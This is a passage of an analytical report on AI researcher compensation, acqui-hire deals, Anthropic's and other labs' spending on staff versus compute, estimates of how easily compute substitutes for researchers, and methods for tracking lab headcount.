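Zuckerberg said in an interview that many of the published numbers were inaccurate, but he acknowledged "an absolute premium" for the most talented people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. None of the sums in the table is therefore certain to the nearest $50 million, though they are unlikely to all be wrong by a factor of ten.

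Other labs paid to keep their staff. Before Meta's hiring campaign became public, OpenAI had reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million and shares worth more than $20 million to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. Eight OpenAI researchers had left for Meta by the end of June 2025. OpenAI's research chief promised to "recalibrate" pay, and in August some employees received bonuses worth millions, as Shibu reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer* (2025).

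Google DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, and paid them their full salaries during that time only to keep their work from rivals.

### How to read a package

A headline total usually combines kinds of pay that differ in value to the recipient, such as cash and shares. Shares normally vest in stages, so the employee gains the right to keep some of them each year and loses the rest by leaving. A new employer often has to replace the unvested shares a recruit gives up. Some of the total may also depend on performance targets or the share price.

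Suppose a lab offers a researcher $200 million over four years, made up as follows.

| Part of the package | Amount | When the researcher gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonus in cash | $20 million | On joining |
| Shares to replace those forfeited at the old employer | $60 million | On joining |
| New shares | $80 million | $20 million a year |
| Performance bonus | $40 million | After four years, if the lab meets its targets |

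A newspaper could accurately report this package as $50 million a year. But $60 million of it replaces old shares the researcher would have received by staying, so moving adds at most $140 million, or $35 million a year. If the lab misses its targets, the gain falls to $25 million a year. A researcher who leaves after one year collects $100 million, half the reported $200 million total.

Meta's packages had most of these features. They included large cash bonuses and compensation for forfeited shares, according to the newsletter article *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch's package was based on maximum bonuses and a strong performance by Meta's shares, according to the Chinese news report *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (凤凰网科技, 2026). That figure was close to the most the contract could have paid, and the average payout could have been far lower.

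Deitke's package of $250 million over four years averages $62.5 million a year, about 150 times the $417,400 that the median Meta employee earned in 2024. But according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), he could receive up to $100 million of it in the first year. If he did, the other three years would average $50 million each, half the first-year amount.

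A lab that thought it would need researchers only briefly would likely pay them this much early on. In the first year of Meta's largest packages, the shares vested immediately, and OpenAI later shortened the vesting period for new employees. But Meta also had an ordinary reason to pay early, because OpenAI researchers already held shares that were rising quickly in value and Meta had to offer something better than a promise of money in 2029.

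Shares in a private company are harder to value. Ning points out that investors in the next funding round set a price for an employee's options, but the employee gets money only when someone outside the company buys them. Vested Meta shares worth $20 million are nearly as good as cash, because the holder can sell them on the stock market. The same amount in a start-up's shares could end up worth several times as much, or nothing.

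### From the largest offers to typical pay

The reports from 2025 are good evidence that at least one company was willing to pay some researchers tens of millions of dollars a year. Several news organisations reached that conclusion separately, and Bosworth partly confirmed it while trying to play it down.

The reported packages are poor evidence of what most researchers earn. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) gives a range of $305,000 to $581,000 a year for Meta's research scientists, from mid-level to senior. An investor told *Fortune* that Zuckerberg had phoned potential recruits with offers of at least $2 million a year, which is about a thirtieth of Deitke's reported annual pay.

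A reported offer also doesn't mean that anyone earned the money. Tulloch turned down the largest reported offer, and Deitke turned down $125 million before accepting more. A refused offer still shows what the buyer was willing to pay, which helps in inferring what labs believe about the future, but it is much weaker evidence of the market price.

Meta may also have had to pay more than other labs to hire the same person. Its weak record in generative AI made some recruits hesitate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Part of the money may have compensated researchers for joining a lab they thought less likely to succeed. If so, the offers reflect Meta's difficulties as well as the researchers' value.

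Trends are especially hard to infer from press reports, because journalists report the most extreme offers they hear about. Suppose one offer in a hundred exceeds $100 million. The chance that at least one offer is that large is about 10% among 10 offers and about 63% among 100. The largest reported offer would therefore probably rise as labs made more offers, even if they paid each recruit no more than before. It could also fall because labs got better at keeping offers secret.

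The people who supply these pay figures have their own reasons for doing so. Altman stood to benefit if researchers felt insulted by a $20 million offer. Meta's managers had to face existing employees who earned a small fraction of what new hires did. Headhunters usually earn a percentage of the salary they negotiate, so they gain when candidates and employers expect high pay.

### Buying a team

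Some of the largest payments for AI talent did not appear as pay because they went to start-ups in acqui-hires. Since 2024, the largest technology companies have often paid to license a start-up's technology and offered jobs to the people they wanted, instead of buying the company. The rest of the start-up stays in business, and it can pass the licence fee on to its investors, much as if they had sold the company.

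In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of his colleagues from the start-up Inflection. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Google made similar deals with Character.AI later that year and with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025.

| Buyer and start-up | Date | Reported price | Who moved | What else the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
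| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Suleyman and most of the staff | A licence |
| Google and Character.AI | 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two founders and others | A non-exclusive licence |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | The chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his team | 49% of the company |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two founders and a small group of researchers | A non-exclusive licence |
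| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | The top engineers | A non-exclusive licence to chip technology |
| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion | Job offers to 109 people | A non-exclusive licence to software for building models |

The Poolside deal appears to be the largest of 2026. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1 billion in what remained of the company, whose three founders stayed. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) notes that such deals let the buyer secure staff and know-how while avoiding the regulatory review that a full purchase can bring. Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire.

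A non-exclusive licence leaves the start-up free to sell the same technology to the buyer's rivals, but the engineers now work for the buyer. This suggests that the buyer wanted exclusive access to the staff more than to the technology. However, the licence may be non-exclusive only to keep regulators from treating the deal as a takeover.

A deal's price per employee can look like a salary from the bidding war, but it doesn't measure what the employees receive. Nvidia's $6 billion deal with Poolside comes to about $55 million for each of the 109 employees. In August 2026, Google was also discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a start-up of about 35 people that builds environments for training coding agents, which would be at least $43 million each. Poolside planned to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, so the people who moved would receive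 much of it only if they owned much of the company. Their pay from Nvidia would be separate.

The price also covers technology that the buyer might otherwise have spent years developing. Mechanize's environments test whether an agent's code works, and Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, describes this testing as the company's actual product. The same article puts the start-up's valuation earlier in 2026 at $500 million, so Google was considering paying three times that for a licence and only some of the staff. The price alone doesn't show whether Google placed a high value on the product, the people, or the chance to stop falling behind in AI coding.

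Scale AI shows how misleading the division can be. Meta's $14.3 billion bought a 49% stake in a working business that supplied training data to AI developers, and Meta kept that stake after Wang changed jobs. At investors' previous valuation of $14 billion for the whole company, the stake would have been worth about $6.9 billion. The other $7.4 billion is a rough upper limit on what Meta paid for Wang and his colleagues, and it is probably too high because the company was growing and the stake might have become more expensive anyway.

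The value of the company that staff leave behind varies just as much. Investors valued the remaining part of Groq at $3.5 billion in August 2026, less than a fifth of the $20 billion Nvidia had paid. But Nvidia's investment in Poolside valued the remaining company at $12 billion before the new money, twice the cost of the licence. If that valuation is realistic, the 109 people accounted for a minority of Poolside's worth.

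Such deals can be bad for the employees the buyer doesn't choose. Ning warns that their options may end up worthless. This makes start-up shares a riskier form of pay and could lead good researchers to ask for more cash.

### What happened to Meta's recruits

Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta, about a year after the company first tried to hire him. He had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). If his contract resembled the six-year offer he had refused, he gave up most of its value by leaving. Wang was still leading the group Tulloch had worked in.

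Meanwhile, Meta kept hiring well-known researchers. In August it recruited Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, who had returned to OpenAI earlier that year (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Although Meta was the highest bidder in the market, it lost more research scientists over one year (785) than it hired (778), according to figures from People in AI that Ning cites.

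This is consistent with a shortage of people, but the totals cover all of Meta's research scientists, including those it dismissed, and don't show whether the people on the largest packages left sooner than others. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% by the same count, so at least one lab was able to expand despite any shortage.

It is unclear whether the highest American offers have risen or fallen since 2025. Tulloch's final pay at Meta is secret, and no individual package reported in 2026 seems to match the one he refused. There are also signs of competition at lower pay levels. Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) reports that the AI start-up Serval was offering engineers a $30,000 signing bonus in November 2026 while trying to fill 100 positions. Globes's *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports that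 companies in Israel were offering sought-after AI researchers 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus options. The average for generative AI developers there was about 46,800 shekels in an earlier survey, but that survey covered a wider range of jobs, so the difference isn't evidence of a rise.

Americans starting their careers did not share in the boom when it began. Nolan cites a 2025 report by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that new graduates made up only 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, even though hiring of more experienced staff had recovered.

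### Higher pay and fewer openings in China

Chinese reports describe pay at more levels. In September 2026, the technology outlet 36Kr interviewed headhunters, recruiters and researchers for an article that Wallstreetcn republished. 36Kr grouped AI staff at large Chinese companies into levels by annual pay, including shares and bonuses.

| Group | Annual package | Approximate value in dollars | Number of people |
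|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | More than 100 million yuan | More than $14 million | A few in each company's model team |
| Senior researchers known across the industry | More than 10 million yuan | More than $1.4 million | 10 to 20 in each large company |
| Exceptional new graduates | 5 million yuan or more | $700,000 or more | Several dozen in each company |
| Ordinary algorithm researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan | $280,000 to $420,000 | The largest group |

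The minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept doubled in a year, from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million. Together with the sharp rise in interns' pay, this suggests that companies were competing for people well below the level of top researchers. At the end of 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raised its spending on bonuses by 35% and lifted the maximum salary at every grade. It also gave its AI staff special shares, linked to its chatbot Doubao, that they could later sell back to the company.

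Another Chinese outlet, Tech Planet, gave more detail in November in *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). A headhunter named Allen recalled moving a key researcher to a leading start-up for 4 million yuan a year, then a high price. In late 2025, a large company began offering the core staff of leading model developers triple their pay, and one start-up responded by raising its core staff's pay to around 10 million yuan. Researchers at DeepSeek's level now expect at least 20 million yuan. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), an English summary, converts this to about $2.8 million.

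However, Allen said that openings for work on general-purpose models had fallen noticeably in 2026, and that only about a dozen organisations in China could still pay for large-scale training. He said companies used to make offers to candidates he would score at 60 or 70 out of 100, but now wanted only those he would score at 80 or 90.

In 2023 and 2024, new PhDs with no experience could earn 3 to 4 million yuan, according to Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruitment at ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan. By 2026, he said, some graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading labs couldn't get a job interview. He thought that even the 100 best people in the field now outnumbered the jobs for them, though he still considered 100 million yuan a year a reasonable salary for a rare genius. 凤凰网科技's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026) summarises his interview with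 the magazine *LatePost*.

These accounts are compatible if companies now want fewer people but pay those they want more. They also suggest that Chinese labs aren't raising pay for all beginners, since interns paid 5,000 yuan a day have already passed a selection that many graduates now fail. However, all of this evidence comes from recruiters and anonymous employees, and Ning cautions that the companies haven't confirmed some of the most widely repeated figures for new graduates.

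Allen and Wei both attribute the combination of rising pay and fewer openings mainly to consolidation, as fewer Chinese companies try to build their own general-purpose models, though automated AI research could produce the same pattern. Allen saw rapid growth in vacancies for robotics, video generation and AI systems that simulate the physical world. Wei expects jobs devoted purely to algorithms to disappear, and thinks AI is widening the gap in value between the best people and everyone else. His forecast suits his own business, since he now runs an AI start-up and has been urging researchers to move into applications.

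36Kr also found evidence of companies hiring to weaken a rival. An employee of one large company said it had approached the ten people it considered most important at a competitor. If they wouldn't join, it encouraged them to start their own businesses and offered to help them find investors, because either outcome would hurt the competitor. ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important areas of research, so that one can take over if a rival hires away the other. It could therefore cut some research jobs if companies stopped bidding for each other's researchers, even if AI had automated none of the work.

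## What company accounts show about spending on staff and compute

A company's accounts cover everyone it employs, while press reports about pay cover a few dozen people at most. The accounts also show the cost of staff alongside the cost of chips, so they could be a better guide than salaries to researchers' share of the total. In the task model, that share keeps falling as AI takes over more of the work.

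The most detailed figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, which also gives the company's figure for AI-written code. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results a week later.

### Anthropic's spending on people and chips

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, so staff accounted for about 26% of the two together. Compute had cost $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Personnel expenses rose 486% over the year, which implies they were about $540 million in the first half of 2025.

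| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | About $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion | 5.9-fold |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Staff as a share of the two | 19% | 26% | |
| Compute spending per dollar spent on staff | $4.34 | $2.84 | |

Spending on people grew faster than spending on chips, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were replacing staff. But Anthropic also warned in the amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

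Anthropic employed more people and spent more on each of them. EconoTimes reports revenue per employee of $1.4 million for the year to September 2025. Revenue that year was $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion, which implies roughly 1,800 to 2,100 employees. Headcount therefore grew 2.5- to 2.9-fold over the following year. If it grew at about the same rate between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the cost per employee roughly doubled.

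Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the increase in personnel expenses to stock-based compensation and $510 million to cash pay. If stock-based compensation had stayed at its 2025 level in dollars, staff would have made up 12% of combined spending on staff and compute in 2026, instead of 26%. That assumption is unrealistic because the company's headcount more than doubled, but the comparison shows how much the trend depends on the value of shares.

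Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter, up from $5.6 billion in the second, according to the research firm Sacra. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. The third-quarter total included about $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

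If Anthropic records the $2 billion in donation charges separately from personnel, about $5.7 billion was left for staff and everything else. Other costs averaged about $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. Unless those costs fell, staff took at most about 25% of the combined spending on staff and compute. The rise in the staff share had probably stopped, at least temporarily. Counting the donation charges as staff costs would change this result, because they exceed Anthropic's average quarterly spending on personnel earlier in the year.

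### From the whole company to research

The 26% figure covers the whole company, including salespeople, lawyers and the chips used to answer customers' questions. The compute share is the fraction of research spending alone that goes to computing rather than to staff and other costs. Chan and colleagues call their version the "capital share of AI R&D spending" and propose it as a measure of how far a lab has automated its research. A lab that hands work from people to AI systems needs to spend more on the chips that run those systems and less on salaries.

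To calculate the compute share from the accounts, an outsider would need to know how much of the compute went to research and how much of the staff cost went to researchers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying it needs compute to develop, train and deploy models. But the $8.945 billion is a single figure for all of these uses.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so about 60% of the total went to research and training. For the second figure, Epoch AI assumed a gross margin of 40%, meaning each dollar of revenue required 60 cents of compute.

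That ratio can't have lasted, because in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent only 55 cents on compute of every kind for each dollar of revenue. Serving customers must have become cheaper relative to what they paid. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* that total compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. How much was left for research depends on how far the cost of serving customers fell, and the table below shows three possibilities.

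| Compute for serving customers, per dollar of revenue | Compute left for research | Compute share if researchers account for half of staff costs | Compute share if they account for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $5.7 billion | 78% | 69% |
| 30 cents | $4.1 billion | 72% | 62% |
| 40 cents | $2.4 billion | 61% | 49% |

These calculations leave out research costs other than staff and compute. All of them are consistent with the published accounts, but in one Anthropic spent more on researchers than on the chips they used, and in another it spent over three times as much on chips as on researchers. Outsiders therefore could not detect a change of ten percentage points in the compute share, although a real change of that size would be important.

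*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a ratio that Anthropic publishes as "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by compute costs. It rose from 0.69 at the end of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 1.72 in the third. Investors can use it to judge whether sales are keeping up with costs, but it can't be used to work out the compute share, because it would rise whether Anthropic served customers more cheaply or cut back on experiments.

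### OpenAI and two Chinese labs

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17 billion, more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute that year. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives Anthropic's compute spending as $7.33 billion, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. OpenAI may have spent a similar share of its expenses on compute once its other suppliers are included. But its headline figures don't separate staff from other costs, and some of the money paid to Microsoft may not have been for compute. The two companies' figures support only the general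 point that they spend more on compute than on staff.

Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, have published more useful accounts, which separate research compute from the compute used to serve customers. Both companies went public in January 2026. Epoch AI compared their figures with its estimates for Anthropic.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Research compute as a share of research compute plus all staff |
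|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,700 million | $2,900 million, including other costs | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | 72% |

The Chinese labs spent a larger share on compute, even though Anthropic is usually thought to be ahead of them in automating its research. Lower salaries in China could explain this. The companies' small size could too, because training even a modest model requires a minimum number of chips.

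Anthropic's 59% is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimated total expenses of $9.7 billion for 2025, about $3 billion less than the prospectus later showed. Most of the difference was in costs other than compute. If Epoch AI's figure for research compute is right, the share could be as low as 44%.

### What else moves the compute share

Even a perfectly measured compute share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion a year on researchers and $6 billion on their compute, a compute share of 75%. If it then spends an extra $4 billion on a training run for its next model, the share rises to 83%, though AI has taken over none of the researchers' work.

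Chip prices have a similar effect. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was twice the multi-year price, the same chips would have cost $2.5 billion under multi-year contracts, and the company's total compute bill would have been $7.4 billion instead of $9.9 billion. As cheaper long-term capacity replaces short-term capacity, the compute share could fall even if researchers use just as many chips.

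By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some commitments running until 2045. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026, more than three times what the company spent on compute in the year before. Some of those payments may appear in the accounts later, as equipment costs. Even so, staff spending would probably have to grow enormously again to keep its current share.

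These contracts also make a rising compute share ambiguous in a downturn. Tully found that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure deals listed in the original prospectus. If sales disappointed, the company could stop hiring or dismiss people within months, but it would still have to pay for most of the chips. Its accounts would then show fewer staff and a higher share of spending on compute, which is the same pattern that would be expected from automation.

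A lab's compute share could also seem to rise or fall if it switched from renting chips to buying them, depending on whether an outsider looked at cash payments or recorded expenses. A company records rent as it uses the chips, but pays for purchased chips at the start and spreads their cost over several years. Anthropic has mostly rented its chips, and its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, but it now plans to buy some of the equipment for its data centres.

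The compute share also includes both chips that run experiments and chips that run automated researchers, but only the latter replace people directly. Chan and colleagues caution that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, and they propose a separate measure of how labs distribute their compute. They suggest that governments develop systems for labs to report both measures confidentially, and that outside groups estimate the distribution of compute from public sources.

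### Inferring substitution from spending

Economists also use spending shares to estimate how easily one input can replace another. Here σ describes how easily a lab can replace researchers with research compute, unlike the elasticity in the task model, which described how easily one research task could replace another. A lab that can't afford many experiments might hire more people to plan each one carefully, while a lab with plenty of chips might try all its ideas and choose among them by their results.

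Let H be the number of researchers, w the cost of each, K the amount of research compute, and r its price per unit. If the lab always chooses the cheapest combination that gets the research done, then:

K/H = c × (w/r)^σ

The number c reflects how useful compute is relative to people under current research methods. The ratio of compute spending to staff spending is rK/(wH), so dividing both sides by w/r gives:

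rK/(wH) = c × (w/r)^(σ−1)

When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab uses more compute per researcher. Whether it also spends a larger share of its budget on compute depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

| σ | Compute per researcher | Ratio of compute spending to staff spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | Rises 3.2-fold | Falls to 0.32 of its former level |
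| 1 | Rises 10-fold | Stays the same |
| 1.5 (substitutes) | Rises 32-fold | Rises 3.2-fold |

An outsider who knew how relative prices and spending had changed could estimate σ. At Anthropic, the ratio of compute to staff spending fell by about 35% in a year, while the cost per employee roughly doubled. If compute prices didn't change, σ would be about 0.4, which would make staff and compute complements. This calculation only illustrates the method, because it combines researchers with sales staff, and compute for experiments with compute for serving customers. It also treats every increase in the recorded value of employees' shares as a deliberate decision to pay more for labour.

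The more fundamental problem is that c can change. Suppose σ is really 0.5 and researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute. If c stayed the same, the spending ratio would fall to 0.32 of its former level. But if new research methods also lead labs to want ten times as much compute per researcher at any given prices, the ratio rises 3.2-fold instead. An outsider who assumed that methods had stayed the same would conclude that σ was 1.5 and that compute was replacing researchers, when they were complements.

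AI research automation is a change of this kind. A coding agent lets one person run many more experiments, so that person can make good use of more compute, and the agent itself runs on chips. The method is therefore least reliable when it would be most informative. Shortages also make it less reliable, because a lab that can't get all the chips it wants at the market price isn't choosing the cheapest combination of staff and compute. Its spending reflects what it could buy rather than what it would have preferred.

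### Two opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, to study whether a shortage of chips would stop AI from rapidly improving itself.

They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using. Pay data came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The remaining pay data came from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites. They had almost no direct data on research compute. *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every lab in every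 year.

The first model uses the amount of research compute directly, as in the formulas above. It gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

The second model instead divides a lab's research compute by the compute used for training, which gives the number of experiments the lab could run at close to full scale. Realistic tests of new ideas need more compute as frontier models grow, so a lab with ten times as many chips may not be able to run more tests if its models are also ten times as large. In this version, σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

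A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose the price of compute falls by 90%, pay doubles, and frontier models and compute per researcher both grow 100-fold. Researchers become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and labs respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher, which implies a σ of about 1.5. But a full-scale experiment now costs ten times as much, so researchers become a fifth as expensive relative to experiments. Each researcher still gets the same number of experiments, which implies a σ of zero.

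Whitfill and Wu checked whether the results survived changes to the data and method.

| Version | Observations | σ using raw compute | σ using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
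| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but the raw-compute model's results vary more than that suggests. With a different calculation of compute prices, its estimate falls to 0.89, which is slightly within the range for complements. Its estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out complements. The frontier-experiments model is more consistent, since every estimate is close to or below zero.

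This consistency may come partly from the assumption about research compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab can run the same number of frontier experiments every year, a third of one. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also argue that if the raw-compute model were right, adding training compute to the equation wouldn't have changed the answer. It did, but this is weak evidence against the model, because their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three, which made a change almost certain.

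The pay data have other limits. Where Whitfill and Wu lacked financial statements, they used the salary of a mid-level researcher and assumed salary was always 40% of total pay. This method misses the highest-paid researchers, and the 40% assumption would be far off for Anthropic in 2026, when stock-based compensation grew by nearly four times as much as cash pay. The data also end before the bidding war of 2025. One advantage of the early end date is that AI was doing little of the research before 2024.

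Chan and colleagues cite the study as one of several reasons to think a compute shortage could slow automated research, though they still find some acceleration plausible. In Thomas Kwa's takeoff model, automation never changes the best split of spending between people and compute, which in effect sets σ at exactly 1, between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials that could measure substitution directly by giving some researchers more compute than others.

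The two estimates have very different implications for researchers' pay. Suppose AI can do everything a researcher does, so that a lab's research labour grows 100-fold while its compute for experiments stays fixed. If labour and compute start with equal weight and σ is 2.58, research output rises about 35-fold, and the output added by one more researcher falls by only a third. If σ is 0.1, output rises about 8% and one more researcher adds practically nothing. Researchers would then lose nearly all their value to the lab even without a takeoff, because the lab would lack the compute to test more ideas.

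## Tracking lab headcount and hiring from outside

Anthropic's accounts give one figure for all its staff, and OpenAI, which is still private, doesn't have to publish accounts. Outsiders have to use what employees and recruiters make public to find out how many researchers a lab employs or whether it still hires beginners. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Source | What it records | Usual delay | Main weakness |
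|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and similar profiles | Employer, job title and dates, as employees enter them | Weeks to months | People update late, and titles are vague |
| Job adverts on labs' own pages | Roles a lab says it wants to fill | Days | One advert may not mean one vacancy |
| US work-visa filings | The salary an employer promises a foreign worker | Months | No shares, and nobody who doesn't need a visa |
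| Self-reported pay sites | Salary, bonus and shares, as employees enter them | Weeks to months | Few entries, which nobody audits |
| Author lists on papers | Who published, and where they worked | A year or more | Nobody whose work stays secret |
| Press reports of moves | Individuals who changed labs | Days | Mostly famous people |

### How the sources work and where they go wrong

Most staff-movement trackers collect the online profiles of people who list a lab as their employer, keep those whose job titles suggest research, and compare the result with an earlier list. They count new names as arrivals and missing names as departures. Relying on job titles makes these counts less accurate, because some labs call both researchers and engineers "members of technical staff" and a researcher who becomes a manager can look like a departure.

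Job adverts are quicker to check, but labs leave some up for years. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI had 749 open adverts, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial archive. One for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been open for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher had been open for two years. OpenAI may hire many people or none through one such advert.

Visa filings are more reliable than a headhunter's estimate because employers declare the salaries in them to the government. TalentProfile, a recruitment blog, gives a range of $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists at OpenAI, and $165,000 to $290,000 for engineers. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $1.5 million for the average OpenAI employee's stock-based compensation. For someone with that much stock, even the highest salary in the range would be less than a third of total pay.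 A lab could therefore double researchers' pay without changing the salaries in its filings. Self-reported pay sites do include stock, but employees of a private company have to guess what theirs is worth.

Author lists are better suited to comparing countries than labs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It found that 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% worked in the United States, down from 46%. Peking University had replaced Google as the top institution.

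Google's fall doesn't necessarily mean that it lost researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's DeepMind lab introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and a lab that publishes less has fewer authors to count. The study also appeared more than a year after researchers submitted the papers it analyzed. It does help show whether fewer people are available for US labs to hire. The share of researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who work in China rose from 57% to 69% in three years. Carnegie Endowment attributes this to a booming job market there and tighter American visa rules, so US labs could hire fewer people even if they wanted just as many.

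Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census data on employers and employees for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. They found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics. This method doesn't rely on what people write in their profiles, but it leaves out researchers who have never published.

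Counts based on press reports are the least stable. Keenable, an automated research tool, produced three lists of researchers who moved between frontier labs from roughly January 2025 to August 2026. *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* has 68 moves, *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers* has 46, and *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* has 21. Even the longest list is far shorter than a list of the 785 research scientists who reportedly left Meta in a single year would be, although many of them probably went to employers that Keenable's lists don't cover.

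### What the trackers found in 2025 and 2026

The broadest count comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. The count includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and members of technical staff, but excludes managers, interns and customer-facing staff. People in AI, the source of the Meta figure, counts research scientists from LinkedIn profiles. Ning warns that its numbers come from self-reported jobs and keyword searches, so companies can be compared only roughly. According to Fortune (2025), the investment firm SignalFire measured how many of the people each company hired over two years had stayed.

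| Lab | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Research scientists, year to August 2026 (People in AI) | Recent hires who stayed, 2025 (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 in 2025 | Up about 150% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 in 2025 | – | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | – | 78% |
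| Meta | – | 3 in 2025 | 778 joined, 785 left | 64% |

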